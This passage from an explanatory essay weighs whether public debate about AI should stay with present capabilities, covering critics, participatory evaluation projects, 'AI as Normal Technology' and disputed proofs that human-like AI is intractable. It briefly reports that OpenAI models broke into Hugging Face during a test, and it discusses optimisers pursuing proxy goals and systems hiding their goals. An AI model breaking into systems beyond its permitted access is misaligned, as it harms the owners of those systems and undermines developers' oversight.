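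The HAWK record gives defenders good reason to ask. Anthropic says that within one year language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years, and it warns against assuming that they will stop improving. Its researchers were already getting results elsewhere, including an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA that needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted texts, where the best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs.

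Cryptography Engineering identifies no limit yet on what AI models can do. Public-key cryptography, which signatures depend on, rests on a few hard mathematical problems, and Cryptography Engineering argues that too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks. It also rejects the claim that AGI has arrived, and compares working with the models to wading in a pond whose floor suddenly drops away, at a line that keeps moving outwards.

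HAWK was easy to abandon because nobody had deployed it. If the same discovery had come a few years after adoption, users would have had to replace HAWK in working systems. Repeated testing can give some warning of such discoveries. The Hacker News describes a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks, released in July 2026, on which five models each broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes. Rerunning it on each new model would at least show whether that number is rising.

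### What Siddarth's organisation has built

The Collective Intelligence Project has tried to put participation into practice. In 2023 it ran Collective Constitutional AI with Anthropic, an exercise in which 1,000 members of the public drew up values for Claude. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, objects that the public's list shaped only part of one training stage and changed none of the company's other decisions. It also thinks the organisers explained too little to participants, and quotes one of the resulting statements, "AI should be more convenient", which seems too vague to test a chatbot against.

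For Global Dialogues, a much larger project, the Collective Intelligence Project ran six rounds of structured discussion in 2025, with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. Participants worried about fairness and misinformation, and wanted explanations and a way to appeal against automated decisions. But 58% also agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% would let an AI system override established rules if it calculated a better outcome. These findings are uncomfortable for an organisation that wants AI to strengthen democracy, and it deserves credit for publishing them.

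A companion project, Weval, turns such views into tests. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias, with more than 70% agreement across the groups on what counts as bias. Before local elections in Sri Lanka, another evaluation found that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers to practical questions about voting.

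In India, the Project and its partners built Samiksha, a set of more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages with over 100,000 human evaluations. The evaluators were paid for each small task, which partly meets the 2021 paper's recommendation that people who supply data should earn something from it.

The effects of this work are harder to establish. In its own review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project says that its evaluations influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning", but it does not name any model that behaves differently as a result.

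Siddarth herself raises the main objection, that public input gives people no leverage over the companies. The Odyssean Institute makes the same complaint about a 2023 OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to test ways of consulting the public. The teams' advice was not binding, and OpenAI kept control of what it released.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, separates supplying data to a system from having "procedural standing", the ability to contest or revise decisions about it. A system can give people more of what they like without giving them any say over the categories it uses. One of his cases is an image generator for public spaces in a project with 30 community organisations. Participants proposed 634 concepts, workshops reduced them to six criteria, and majority voting turned people's judgments into preferences between pairs of images. People preferred the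 retrained model's images more often than the original's, but many of their comparisons had been neutral. Mushkani argues that a neutral answer may record a real disagreement that nobody should force into a choice.

Siddarth proposes connecting the people who test models to someone with power, so that they aren't "shouting into the void". She gives the example of ultrasound scans in India. The law there restricts them because some families abort girls, and she says language models have made the scans easier to get. Developers who do all their testing in a few rich places are unlikely to notice such a problem, and Indian civil society groups have no direct way to make them fix it.

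Governments can influence AI developers through what they buy. The Collective Intelligence Project wants Samiksha to inform decisions about which models Indian public bodies may use, and it hopes several governments will build its tests into procurement by 2027. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes as a critic of most schemes for democratizing AI, recommends a compatible approach of putting less effort into new forms of participation and more into making existing public administration democratic. A health ministry can refuse to buy a model that fails a test in Hindi, which gives it leverage that survey respondents lack, although so far this is mostly a plan.

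## The argument over keeping public discussion to present capabilities

In the summer of 2021, a few months before *How AI Fails Us* appeared, Daron Acemoglu wrote a Washington Post article about the dangers of AI. He named several prominent people who feared superintelligence, including Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, and told readers to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He wrote that nearly all progress had come on narrow tasks and involved nothing close to true reasoning, yet companies and governments were already using AI to replace workers and watch citizens. He ended by advising people to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence", which is further than the joint paper goes.

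The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that the conclusion does not follow. Climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, he pointed out, and nobody takes that as proof that it won't cause famine by 2100. He is right that present harm is no evidence against future harm. His claim that the article contains no other argument is less fair. The passage he quotes also includes the claim that AI is narrow and can't reason. If that were true and stayed true, it would be a reason to think superintelligence is remote.

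Alexander also looked into AI's effect on jobs, the present harm that Acemoglu called "most ominous". A study Acemoglu had co-written found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but found no discernible effect on employment or wages across occupations or industries. So in 2021 mass unemployment from AI was itself a forecast, and a strict ban on speculation would have ruled out most of Acemoglu's own article.

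### A strong rule and a weak one

The rule that public discussion should keep to present capabilities has a strong and a weak version. The strong version bars any discussion of future systems. The weak version allows claims about the future if they are tied to named systems, measurable resources or other evidence.

Acemoglu's closing advice amounts to the strong rule, at least for superintelligence. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, comes close to it in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender 2026). She finds the term "AI" incoherent and holds that nothing sold under it is, or soon will be, what the sellers claim, which leaves little to discuss about future capabilities. Still, she asks other writers to define the technology they mean, and someone worried about a particular future model could do that.

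Most of the other critics accept the weak rule. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, objects to AGI as the "sole focus" of debate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and would borrow forecasting methods from other fields. Although O'Sullivan is hostile to the subject, he counts "even the pursuit of AGI itself" among the choices that citizens should make, and he suggests international limits on the most dangerous research.

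Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, are harder to place. Their essay *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) uses the phrase "actually-existing AI" and builds on their work with James Evans, who wrote the 2021 paper with six others. They hope to move debate "decisively away" from whether AI will profoundly transform the human condition. That aim seems to follow the strong rule, but they also predict what "any plausible version of AGI descended from current technologies" will be unable to do.

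Between them, these writers make four main claims: that AI's limits make superintelligence remote, that talk of it draws attention from present harms, that nobody can check speculation about it, and that such talk benefits the companies that warn about it.

### The limits of existing systems

Bender argues that people make sense of a sentence by imagining what its author was trying to convey, so fluent text from a program leads them to imagine a mind that isn't there. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, a program that used simple rules, mostly to turn her statements into questions. Bender thinks today's chatbots produce the same illusion with more complicated programs. She argues that they manipulate the forms of words, and that a good score on a finite set of test questions doesn't show that they reason.

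Even if Bender is right about understanding, a machine may not need it to outdo people. A chess program wins without understanding what a bishop is, and the attack on HAWK recovers a working key whether or not the model understood lattices. Bender's argument supports remoteness only if the tasks people worry about require understanding in her sense. She also says that the systems grouped under "AI" are separate and built for their own purposes. That is true of AlphaFold and a chess engine, but a single chatbot can now translate a letter, write a program and look for flaws in a cipher.

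Farrell and Shalizi rely on a limit from statistics, which is that a model trained to do well on average loses some accuracy in rare cases, and its output may give no sign that a case is rare. A human official can use a strange case to rethink what the policy means, whereas a program applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence.

The other limit Farrell and Shalizi describe comes from conflicts between goals and has little to do with machines. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and getting help quickly to the unemployed. Calculation can't settle that choice, because the two goals have no common unit. This is a good argument against replacing a civil service with AGI, an idea that people near power have taken seriously. A person close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting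 project, told one of them that firing large numbers of experts would not endanger national security, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the positions anyway.

However, a machine that can't settle political trade-offs might still be very good at breaking into computers. Neither argument resolves the factual questions of whether machine intelligence has a ceiling and whether chips or electricity will run short first.

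### Attention as a limited supply

A more charitable reading of Acemoglu's article is that he was giving advice about priorities. People can worry about only so much, so they should worry about what is already happening. O'Sullivan, who makes this case at greatest length, argues that while people debate whether AGI might wipe out humanity, they aren't discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device monitors bathroom breaks, or the content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse so that a program can learn to filter them.

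His evidence comes largely from law. President Biden's executive order on AI placed its strongest requirements on large models trained above a certain amount of computing power, and Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. But by his own account the American order also dealt with civil rights and labour, and the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms as well as anticipated ones. To establish the distraction claim, he would have to show that warehouse workers would be better protected if fewer people talked about superintelligence, and he can't establish that causal link by reasoning about rhetoric.

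Loi and colleagues make a version of the argument that depends less on what legislators do. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, the product outweighs any present wrong, including a violation of human rights. They think researchers on near-term and long-term risks could learn from one another, but not while one side uses a method of counting that always overrides the other's concerns.

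This is a sound criticism of that method, but it doesn't apply to someone who fears a catastrophe within ten years, because most of the people at risk are already alive and the sum doesn't have to include future generations. Loi and colleagues also report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but they don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or surveillance.

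Alexander doubts that the two subjects compete. He suggests that research explaining how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions could later help people find out whether a more capable system is hiding its goals.

### Predictions that nobody can check

Expected-value calculations work best for events like coin tosses, where anyone can repeat the trial and count the results. AGI has never happened, so researchers estimate the probability of AGI by 2030 by asking experts for their personal judgement. Loi and colleagues call the resulting estimate false precision. O'Sullivan adds that, since at least the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI in a couple of decades. He thinks the moving date is useful to them because it is close enough to justify investment now but distant enough to put off accountability.

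Both complaints are reasons to distrust a confident percentage, but neither shows that the event won't happen. A person who ignores superintelligence is also relying on an estimate of its likelihood, even if it is unstated. The critics also make claims that nobody can test today, such as Farrell and Shalizi's claim that no descendant of current technology will replace bureaucracy.

A rule of discussing only present AI is sensible for people who already believe that nothing drastic is coming soon, but it would look reckless to people who believe the opposite, so it isn't neutral between forecasts. Farrell comes close to conceding this in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*. He says the social shocks of present AI look like "irrelevant froth" to anyone convinced by *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway self-improvement that Alexander helped to write, and "anything but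 irrelevant" to anyone else.

The weak rule, under which the forecaster has to name a system, a date and a result that would count as failure, avoids this difficulty. Other people can then check the claim, although they may have to wait.

### Who gains from the warnings

O'Sullivan observes that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it, and argues that they fend off democratic oversight by claiming a special responsibility. He thinks events at OpenAI in November 2023 exposed the real priorities. The board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour, and Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Altman then returned, and most of the board members who had removed him left.

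Loi and colleagues explain why extinction is a convenient risk for a company to talk about. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. A rule on discrimination or water use, by contrast, would cost money this year. Bender thinks that "AI" was a marketing term from the start, chosen partly to appeal to a funder. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she says that companies now use it to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

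Even if all of this is true of the companies' motives, their warnings may still be correct. A firm that sells flood defences profits from talk of floods, whether or not the river is rising. The companies' motives are a good reason to give little weight to their unsupported claims and to look for people who have nothing to sell. Some of those people are also worried, including Hawking and Russell, whom Acemoglu had put on his own list.

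If companies benefit when the public thinks AGI is inevitable, silence about AGI would be an odd remedy, because it would leave the companies as the only ones talking about it, which would hardly hurt them. O'Sullivan seems to recognize this, since he wants citizens to argue about the goal.

### Judging a goal before anyone reaches it

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden, agree with the critics that existing AI systems raise many more pressing concerns, and that most of today's problems come from AI that falls short of expectations. They still want the public to discuss AGI, because five of the world's seven most valuable companies had made it their explicit mission. They argue that building AGI is a choice, that a few people at a few companies are making it for everyone, and that debates about guardrails skip the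 earlier question of whether to build AGI at all. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies decided to hold back.

Lazar and Pascal worry more that people will obey AGI than that it will rebel. If AGI were better than most humans at designing and enforcing rules, schools, workplaces and government agencies would have a strong reason to let it do so. They might next let it choose which tasks to pursue, and eventually let it set priorities for the whole society. Even if its designers made it perfectly controllable, it could still end democracy, because people might fail to use that control. Lazar and Pascal point to decades of work on automation in which people who had to step in at a critical moment failed to do so.

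This argument depends only on powerful companies spending heavily to build AGI, not on AGI being close. Lazar and Pascal report that its builders expected it in two to five years, which adds urgency. The argument fits well with the 2021 paper's definition of actually existing AI, which includes the aspiration to build AGI. It is weaker on what the public would be voting on. Lazar and Pascal define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person, and courts could argue for years about whether a given model met that standard.

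The slow pace of lawmaking also counts against the strong rule. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, so legislators had to add provisions on general-purpose models to a text that was already under negotiation. People drafting a law that will take three years to pass have to consider the AI systems that will exist by then. That is a reason to start early, but it doesn't settle what the law should require, and a law based on a wrong forecast may be worse than a late one.

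Descriptions of what AI can do now go out of date in months. In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 wrote that the technology's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Within weeks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had released Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) describes as the models that brought life-changing AI into the present. The magazine's "will stall" was a forecast, and many statements that AI "cannot" do something also contain an implicit forecast. A writer who wanted to keep to present capabilities would have to date every claim and keep retesting it, and academic publishing is badly suited to that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Transformer that by the time a peer-reviewed paper comes out, its point is irrelevant.

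### The charge that the left has talked itself out of the debate

Transformer, a publication about AI and politics, quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, all of which describe language models as devices that only predict or rearrange words. It argues that much of the intellectual left considers the matter settled. It also quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who says the left has "completely abdicated" its part in discussing humanity's long-term future.

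The article traces this view to Bender, who has written that a system trained only on linguistic form "cannot in principle" learn meaning. Because the claim is about what is possible in principle, no improvement in the models could count against it. Bender knows that this is a philosophical claim, but people who repeat it third-hand tend to think it is a finding about what the software can do. A correct description of a mechanism doesn't tell us how large its effects are, which Transformer illustrates well with a comparison to climate change. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds like too little to matter until one learns how the molecule absorbs infrared radiation.

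Other parts of the charge are weaker. The article treats as absurd the left-wing critics' expectation that bosses will replace workers with AI that can't do the work, but employers often make bad purchases, and the workers they dismiss lose their jobs whether or not the AI works. Its main evidence is a selection of quotations, and it lists exceptions, including Senator Bernie Sanders. One reader complained that it cites accurate criticisms from the left and then accuses the critics of refusing to listen.

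The charge is fair to writers who treat next-word prediction as the end of the discussion. It doesn't fit O'Sullivan or AlgorithmWatch, who write about superintelligence at length, and it fits the 2021 authors poorly. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that one of them, Glen Weyl, said in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence had existed for thousands of years as a collective system. Farrell and Shalizi similarly date the Singularity to the Industrial Revolution. These redefinitions keep superintelligence under discussion and put human institutions at the centre of it, but they don't address what would happen if machines came to depend less on those institutions.

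### AI as a normal technology

The best-known middle position comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). *AI as Normal Technology* calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so the word doesn't mean minor. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

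Their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, had covered AI's present and near-term effects. In September 2025 they explained that they had renamed it AI as Normal Technology because they wanted to write about the medium term. Two of the most prominent critics of AI hype had therefore chosen to move away from the strong rule. They still limit how far ahead to look. They say people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would be like, but trying to predict computers would have been futile.

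Their central claim is that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, and that deployment gives institutions many chances to intervene. A breakthrough tomorrow wouldn't undermine this view, they say, because they expect slow effects even from fast progress. They are more willing to predict capabilities than consequences, and they note that an *AI 2027* co-author predicted capabilities well but consequences badly in a 2021 forecast.

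*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. That is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that they were only recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal. A legal review in Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so it isn't a general case against regulation.

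The most thorough reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It disputes that cautious institutions determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for detecting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that many people can use a technology without using it much. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

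The AI Futures Project cares most about use by the government, the military and the AI laboratories. A laboratory that uses AI to speed up its own research needs no customers and faces little regulation. The group argues that if this research led to much more capable systems, those systems could help overcome the remaining obstacles to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology. This is the main factual disagreement between them, and it explains why the AI Futures Project refuses to set "speculative" risks aside.

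OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, before any customer was using them for that purpose. This challenges the claim that risks arise only at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that software that can reach the internet is already deployed, even if its makers are still testing it. But if so, some of the most important chances to intervene arise inside the companies, where the public has the least say.

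Their own plans apply the weak rule and would help to settle the matter. They want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents cross thresholds that matter in the real world, and they accept that such crossings would make their theory harder to defend.

### When present harms add to later danger

Loi and colleagues propose that the harms AI does now may make a catastrophe more likely. They argue that human rights violations weaken democracy, that a weaker democracy is worse at getting people to act together, and that a society that can't act together can't deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one caused by a misaligned AI, and complain that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model.

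Lazar and Pascal argue that people already defer too easily to computer systems that everyone knows are flawed, and would bring the same habit to a system that was usually right. A benefits office that learns now to overrule its software when the software is wrong would be better prepared for such a system later.

Both arguments are valid if their links hold, and Loi and colleagues admit that the links in theirs need empirical research. A long chain is also fragile, because democracies sometimes recover from abuses and governments have cooperated against common threats without being democratic. If the links hold, someone who worries only about extinction has a reason to care about a biased welfare system today. A supporter of the strong rule can't use this argument, though, because it is about what AI may do in the future.

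## Whether theory sets a limit to machine intelligence

The case for leaving superintelligence out of public discussion would be very strong if superintelligence were impossible, because nobody would need to wait for a forecast to fail. Siddarth and colleagues do not quite say it is impossible. They call the vision behind actually existing AI "theoretically unpersuasive and even implausible", and they aim much of their theoretical criticism at its commitment to autonomy. Three years later, a group of cognitive scientists went further and published what they described as a formal proof that nobody can build a human-like mind in any practical amount of time.

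### Intelligence as a social ability

Most definitions of intelligence concern solving useful problems and planning to reach a goal. Siddarth and colleagues argue that people do both mainly as members of groups. They cite research on cultural evolution, which found that anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly while they lacked institutions for sharing and remembering what they learned. They also cite the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argued in 2017 that reasoning is a social skill people developed to justify themselves to others and to judge others' justifications.

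This is good evidence about people but weaker evidence about what a machine needs, because a language model starts with much of what those institutions preserved. When a toolmaker died without pupils, the technique was lost. A model trained on the published record of chemistry starts with roughly what chemists already know. It depends on society for what people have already written, but we can't tell from the history of stone tools whether it also needs a living person's help with the next step. The model that broke HAWK depended heavily on published papers, but its human supervisor was not an expert on lattices.

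Siddarth and colleagues also deny that intelligence is one general quality that applies equally well to every problem. People who hold that view often appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that one simple kind of machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it has enough time and memory. Siddarth and colleagues reply that such results are "essentially irrelevant within any finite time interval", because some designs are vastly faster than others at particular tasks. They point out that engineers keep returning to specialised hardware, most recently for neural networks.

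The argument is right about speed. A machine that could eventually solve any problem is no use to someone who needs an answer this week. But a system can be general in the ordinary sense without being the best possible design for anything. It only has to do well at most of what people do, and it can use a calculator or a chess program for the rest, as people do. The hardware example also fits the argument poorly, because a single neural network running on those specialised chips can do many unrelated jobs.

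### Goodhart's law

The third objection to autonomy is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it the target. Siddarth and colleagues think autonomous systems are especially vulnerable to it, above all those that pursue ambitious goals with few limits on their time and few people to check them.

A more powerful optimiser can make the problem worse. Suppose a machine ranks a thousand plans by a score equal to each plan's true value plus an error, where value and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winning plan's lead over a typical plan then comes from error. If the machine searches a million plans instead, the winner's score and true value both rise, but the score overstates the value by more. If very large errors are more common than very large values, a wide enough search will mostly find plans whose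 high scores come from error.

This is a sound reason to be careful with powerful optimisers, but it doesn't limit how powerful they can become. It even fits badly with the claim that autonomous intelligence is implausible, since a machine would have to be possible to pursue the wrong goal too well. AI safety researchers fear superintelligence for much the same reason, and the authors acknowledge that much of those researchers' work aims to avoid such failures. The authors could answer that failed attempts also do damage, and that a news feed can spread hatred without being superhuman.

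Siddarth and colleagues propose limited systems "deeply integrated into social and communicative frameworks" as a remedy. That would help if the people around a system could see when raising its score no longer served its purpose, and could stop it. But social life alone doesn't prevent the failures Goodhart's law describes. Schools teach to the test, and Siddarth and colleagues themselves blame Goodhart-like failures in central planning for "giant cities no one wants to occupy".

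### Counting course schedules

To support their case against autonomy, Siddarth and colleagues claim in a footnote to the paper that defining a student's preferences over one semester's course schedules at a typical university would take more space than all the computers on the planet have. They conclude that optimising most objectives that matter is "impossible". They also argue that a computer system with access to other systems will usually do better by communicating with them than by working alone.

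A university with 150 courses shows where such a claim could come from. If a schedule can be any subset of the courses, each course is either in or out, so there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible schedules, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵. No computer could store a value for each of them. But this total includes the student who takes nothing and the student who takes all 150 courses. If everyone takes exactly five, and the order doesn't matter, the number of schedules is

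150 × 149 × 148 × 147 × 146 ÷ 120 = 591,600,030.

At 8 bytes per value, the whole list takes about 4.7 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. The paper may be referring to the number of different rankings a student could have, which is too large to count. But any one of those rankings takes only about 2 gigabytes to record.

The footnote cites Budish and Kessler's *Bringing Real Market Participants' Real Preferences into the Lab* (2016), a study of how the Wharton business school assigns places on its courses. Budish and Kessler write that a semester there might offer "hundreds of millions of schedules", which is consistent with the smaller figure. Their point was that people can't be expected to rank that many schedules by hand.

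Their solution was to ask students for much less. Each student gave courses a value from 1 to 100, and could add or subtract points for a pair of courses that went well or badly together. With 150 courses, that comes to at most 150 values and 11,175 adjustments. Students can't express every preference this way, such as wanting three particular courses only if they get all three, but the computer can score any schedule by adding up the numbers. As Budish and Kessler point out, it never has to write out the full ranking. It only looks for the best schedule that a student can afford with an equal budget of artificial money. That search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. At this size it is quick in practice, and the working system completes billions of these searches.

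They tested the method on 132 Wharton students, who chose from 25 course sections. The students reported their preferences "accurately enough" for the new method to beat the school's existing auction on every measure of efficiency and fairness, although not every difference was statistically significant. Reporting mistakes still eliminated a good part of the possible gain. Wharton adopted the system in 2013, and the share of students who called course allocation effective or very effective rose from 24% to 53%.

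The storage claim is therefore wrong for schedules of ordinary length, and it doesn't show that optimisation is impossible. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because some problems have too many combinations to list, and a system needs shortcuts or outside help to solve them. At Wharton, though, the limit was the students' ability to say what they wanted, which more memory would not have improved. That is a better reason to involve people than the one in the footnote, but the result was still a central computer that assigns everyone's classes, and students in the experiment found it hard to see how its method worked.

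### A proof about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the boldest formal claim of a limit. They accept that human thought can be understood as computation but deny that engineers can therefore reproduce it. They say they prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any AI built in the short run is "at best" a decoy.

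A problem is intractable when the time needed to solve it grows so fast with the size of the input that large cases cannot be solved in practice. If each extra binary digit of input doubles the work, a hundred extra digits multiply it by about 10³⁰.

The proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under generous conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a source that pairs situations with what people did in them, and has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves as people do. The bar is low. Write s for a situation, B for the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ for the behaviours that would count as human in that situation. The program A succeeds if

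Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. If five behaviours out of a hundred would pass as human, guessing works 5% of the time, and the program has to do a little better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the length of the situations, n, grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Ingenia only has to find such a program with a probability that isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

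They then connect it to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. Someone receives examples, each a string of binary digits with a one-digit label, and is promised that one of two things is true. They must determine which: either a short, efficient program predicts the label every time, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could give it the labelled strings, with each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour". If a perfect program existed, the method would have a fair chance of returning one that beat a coin toss, and a test on fresh examples would show this. If no good program existed, nothing the method returned could pass the test. Repeating the procedure would settle which case was true, so the fast method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance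 quickly. Nobody expects that problem to have a fast solution, so there should be no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

### Where the proof fails

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the mistake to where the examples come from. The argument introduces the problem with examples of human behaviour, but its formal proof allows examples from any source that an efficient program could generate. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail completely on an arbitrary source, and it would then be no help with Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore works only for a method that can learn from every such source, which is far harder than learning to act like a person.

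Human behaviour is very different from an arbitrary data source. A record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess, and photographs of the world have layers of structure that random dots lack. A source that scrambled every situation with a cryptographic function would be easy to generate but infeasible to learn from, and nobody has shown that human life contains much scrambling of this kind.

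Guerzhoy shows why this matters by replacing "AGI" in the proof with the recognition of photographs in ImageNet, a labelled collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that this task is intractable too, yet a neural network was doing it in 2012. The same substitution works for telling dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the pixels. The Wharton computer is another example of the gap, because its searches are hard in the worst case but students don't ask for worst cases.

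Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof would first require defining "human-like" precisely and describing the data mathematically, which nobody has done. A repair might rely on the claim that people can follow any algorithm, including ones whose output can't be predicted. But people have limited memory and usually need pen and paper for long procedures. The learning problem may become much easier if the data include the written steps, but without them it may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

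A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no learning method is guaranteed to beat another on an arbitrary problem, but a good model does exist for any particular computable problem. Image-recognition networks did well partly because their design suited pictures, and a design that suits human behaviour may or may not exist.

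van Rooij and colleagues had argued that because they gave Ingenia such generous conditions, the real task must be at least as hard. But as Guerzhoy notes, they made one part of the task harder by requiring success on every source, so their result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

The reply succeeds as a criticism of the proof, which is all Guerzhoy intended. He doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Today's language models predict human writing far better than chance. This doesn't settle the question, because the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with size, and no single model can refute that. But it does make it hard to believe that ordinary human data are among the intractable cases.

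Even a correct proof would have limited only how well machines can imitate people. A system could be poor at behaving like a person and still be very good at finding vulnerabilities in software or, as recent AI results show, at proving theorems. The complaint about decoys is sounder as advice to psychologists. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from June 2026, warns that the field of AI has a history of mistaking its artifacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds. Psychologists don't need a theorem to see that a model may answer a questionnaire as people do but reach its answers in a completely different way.

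Other claims of a limit in principle are narrower or less formal. Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that neural networks can't produce AGI at any scale, but the argument is conceptual rather than a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan prove, in the tradition of Gödel and Turing, that a system can't match people on every task if it never makes a false claim and people trust it to be accurate. Such a system can avoid false claims by declining to answer.

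Turing's work on the halting problem suggests how this can happen. A program could ask the system whether the program itself will ever stop, then do the opposite of what the system predicts. An accurate system has to decline to answer. A person who trusts the system can work out that it will decline, and can therefore tell what the program will do. The limit is real, but it appears in questions built around the system's own answers, and it doesn't restrict a system that sometimes makes mistakes, as all existing ones do.

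### One intelligence or many

Even if no proof rules out a general machine intelligence, an older objection remains, that the phrase doesn't refer to anything. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that researchers hold, often without saying so. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a setting, with no common scale. Siddarth and her co-authors are closer to the pluralists.

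A formula from 2007 by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter puts the realist view in its purest form. It defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π,

where V is how well the agent does in an environment μ, and w is the weight given to that environment. The sum runs over all the environments in some very large set. To a pluralist, the weights are where the trouble lies. Someone has to decide how much navigating a desert should count against navigating a forest, and two people who choose differently may rank the same agents in opposite orders.

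Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This method works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, by different means. A pluralist answers that human observers impose the description "route planning" and that the ant has no such problem.

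Realists and pluralists also read the same results differently. When larger models improve steadily across many tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better performance on those particular tests. When a model fails at something simple, realists tend to blame the engineering, while pluralists tend to blame a basic mismatch between the machine and the task. Realists worry most about superintelligence, while pluralists worry most about separate dangers in separate fields. These differences help explain why the release of a new model rarely ends the argument over what the public should discuss.

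Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that helps a creature survive in its own setting counts as intelligence, the word applies to everything that has survived and explains nothing. They suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, would then be more useful. That seems right, and it makes the dispute matter less to whether machine intelligence has a limit. A bank that an AI has hacked doesn't need to know whether the AI is intelligent on a universal scale. A pluralist can deny that superintelligence is a single thing and still accept that a machine might outdo people at hacking, persuasion and chemistry, one after another.

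### Weyl's superintelligence

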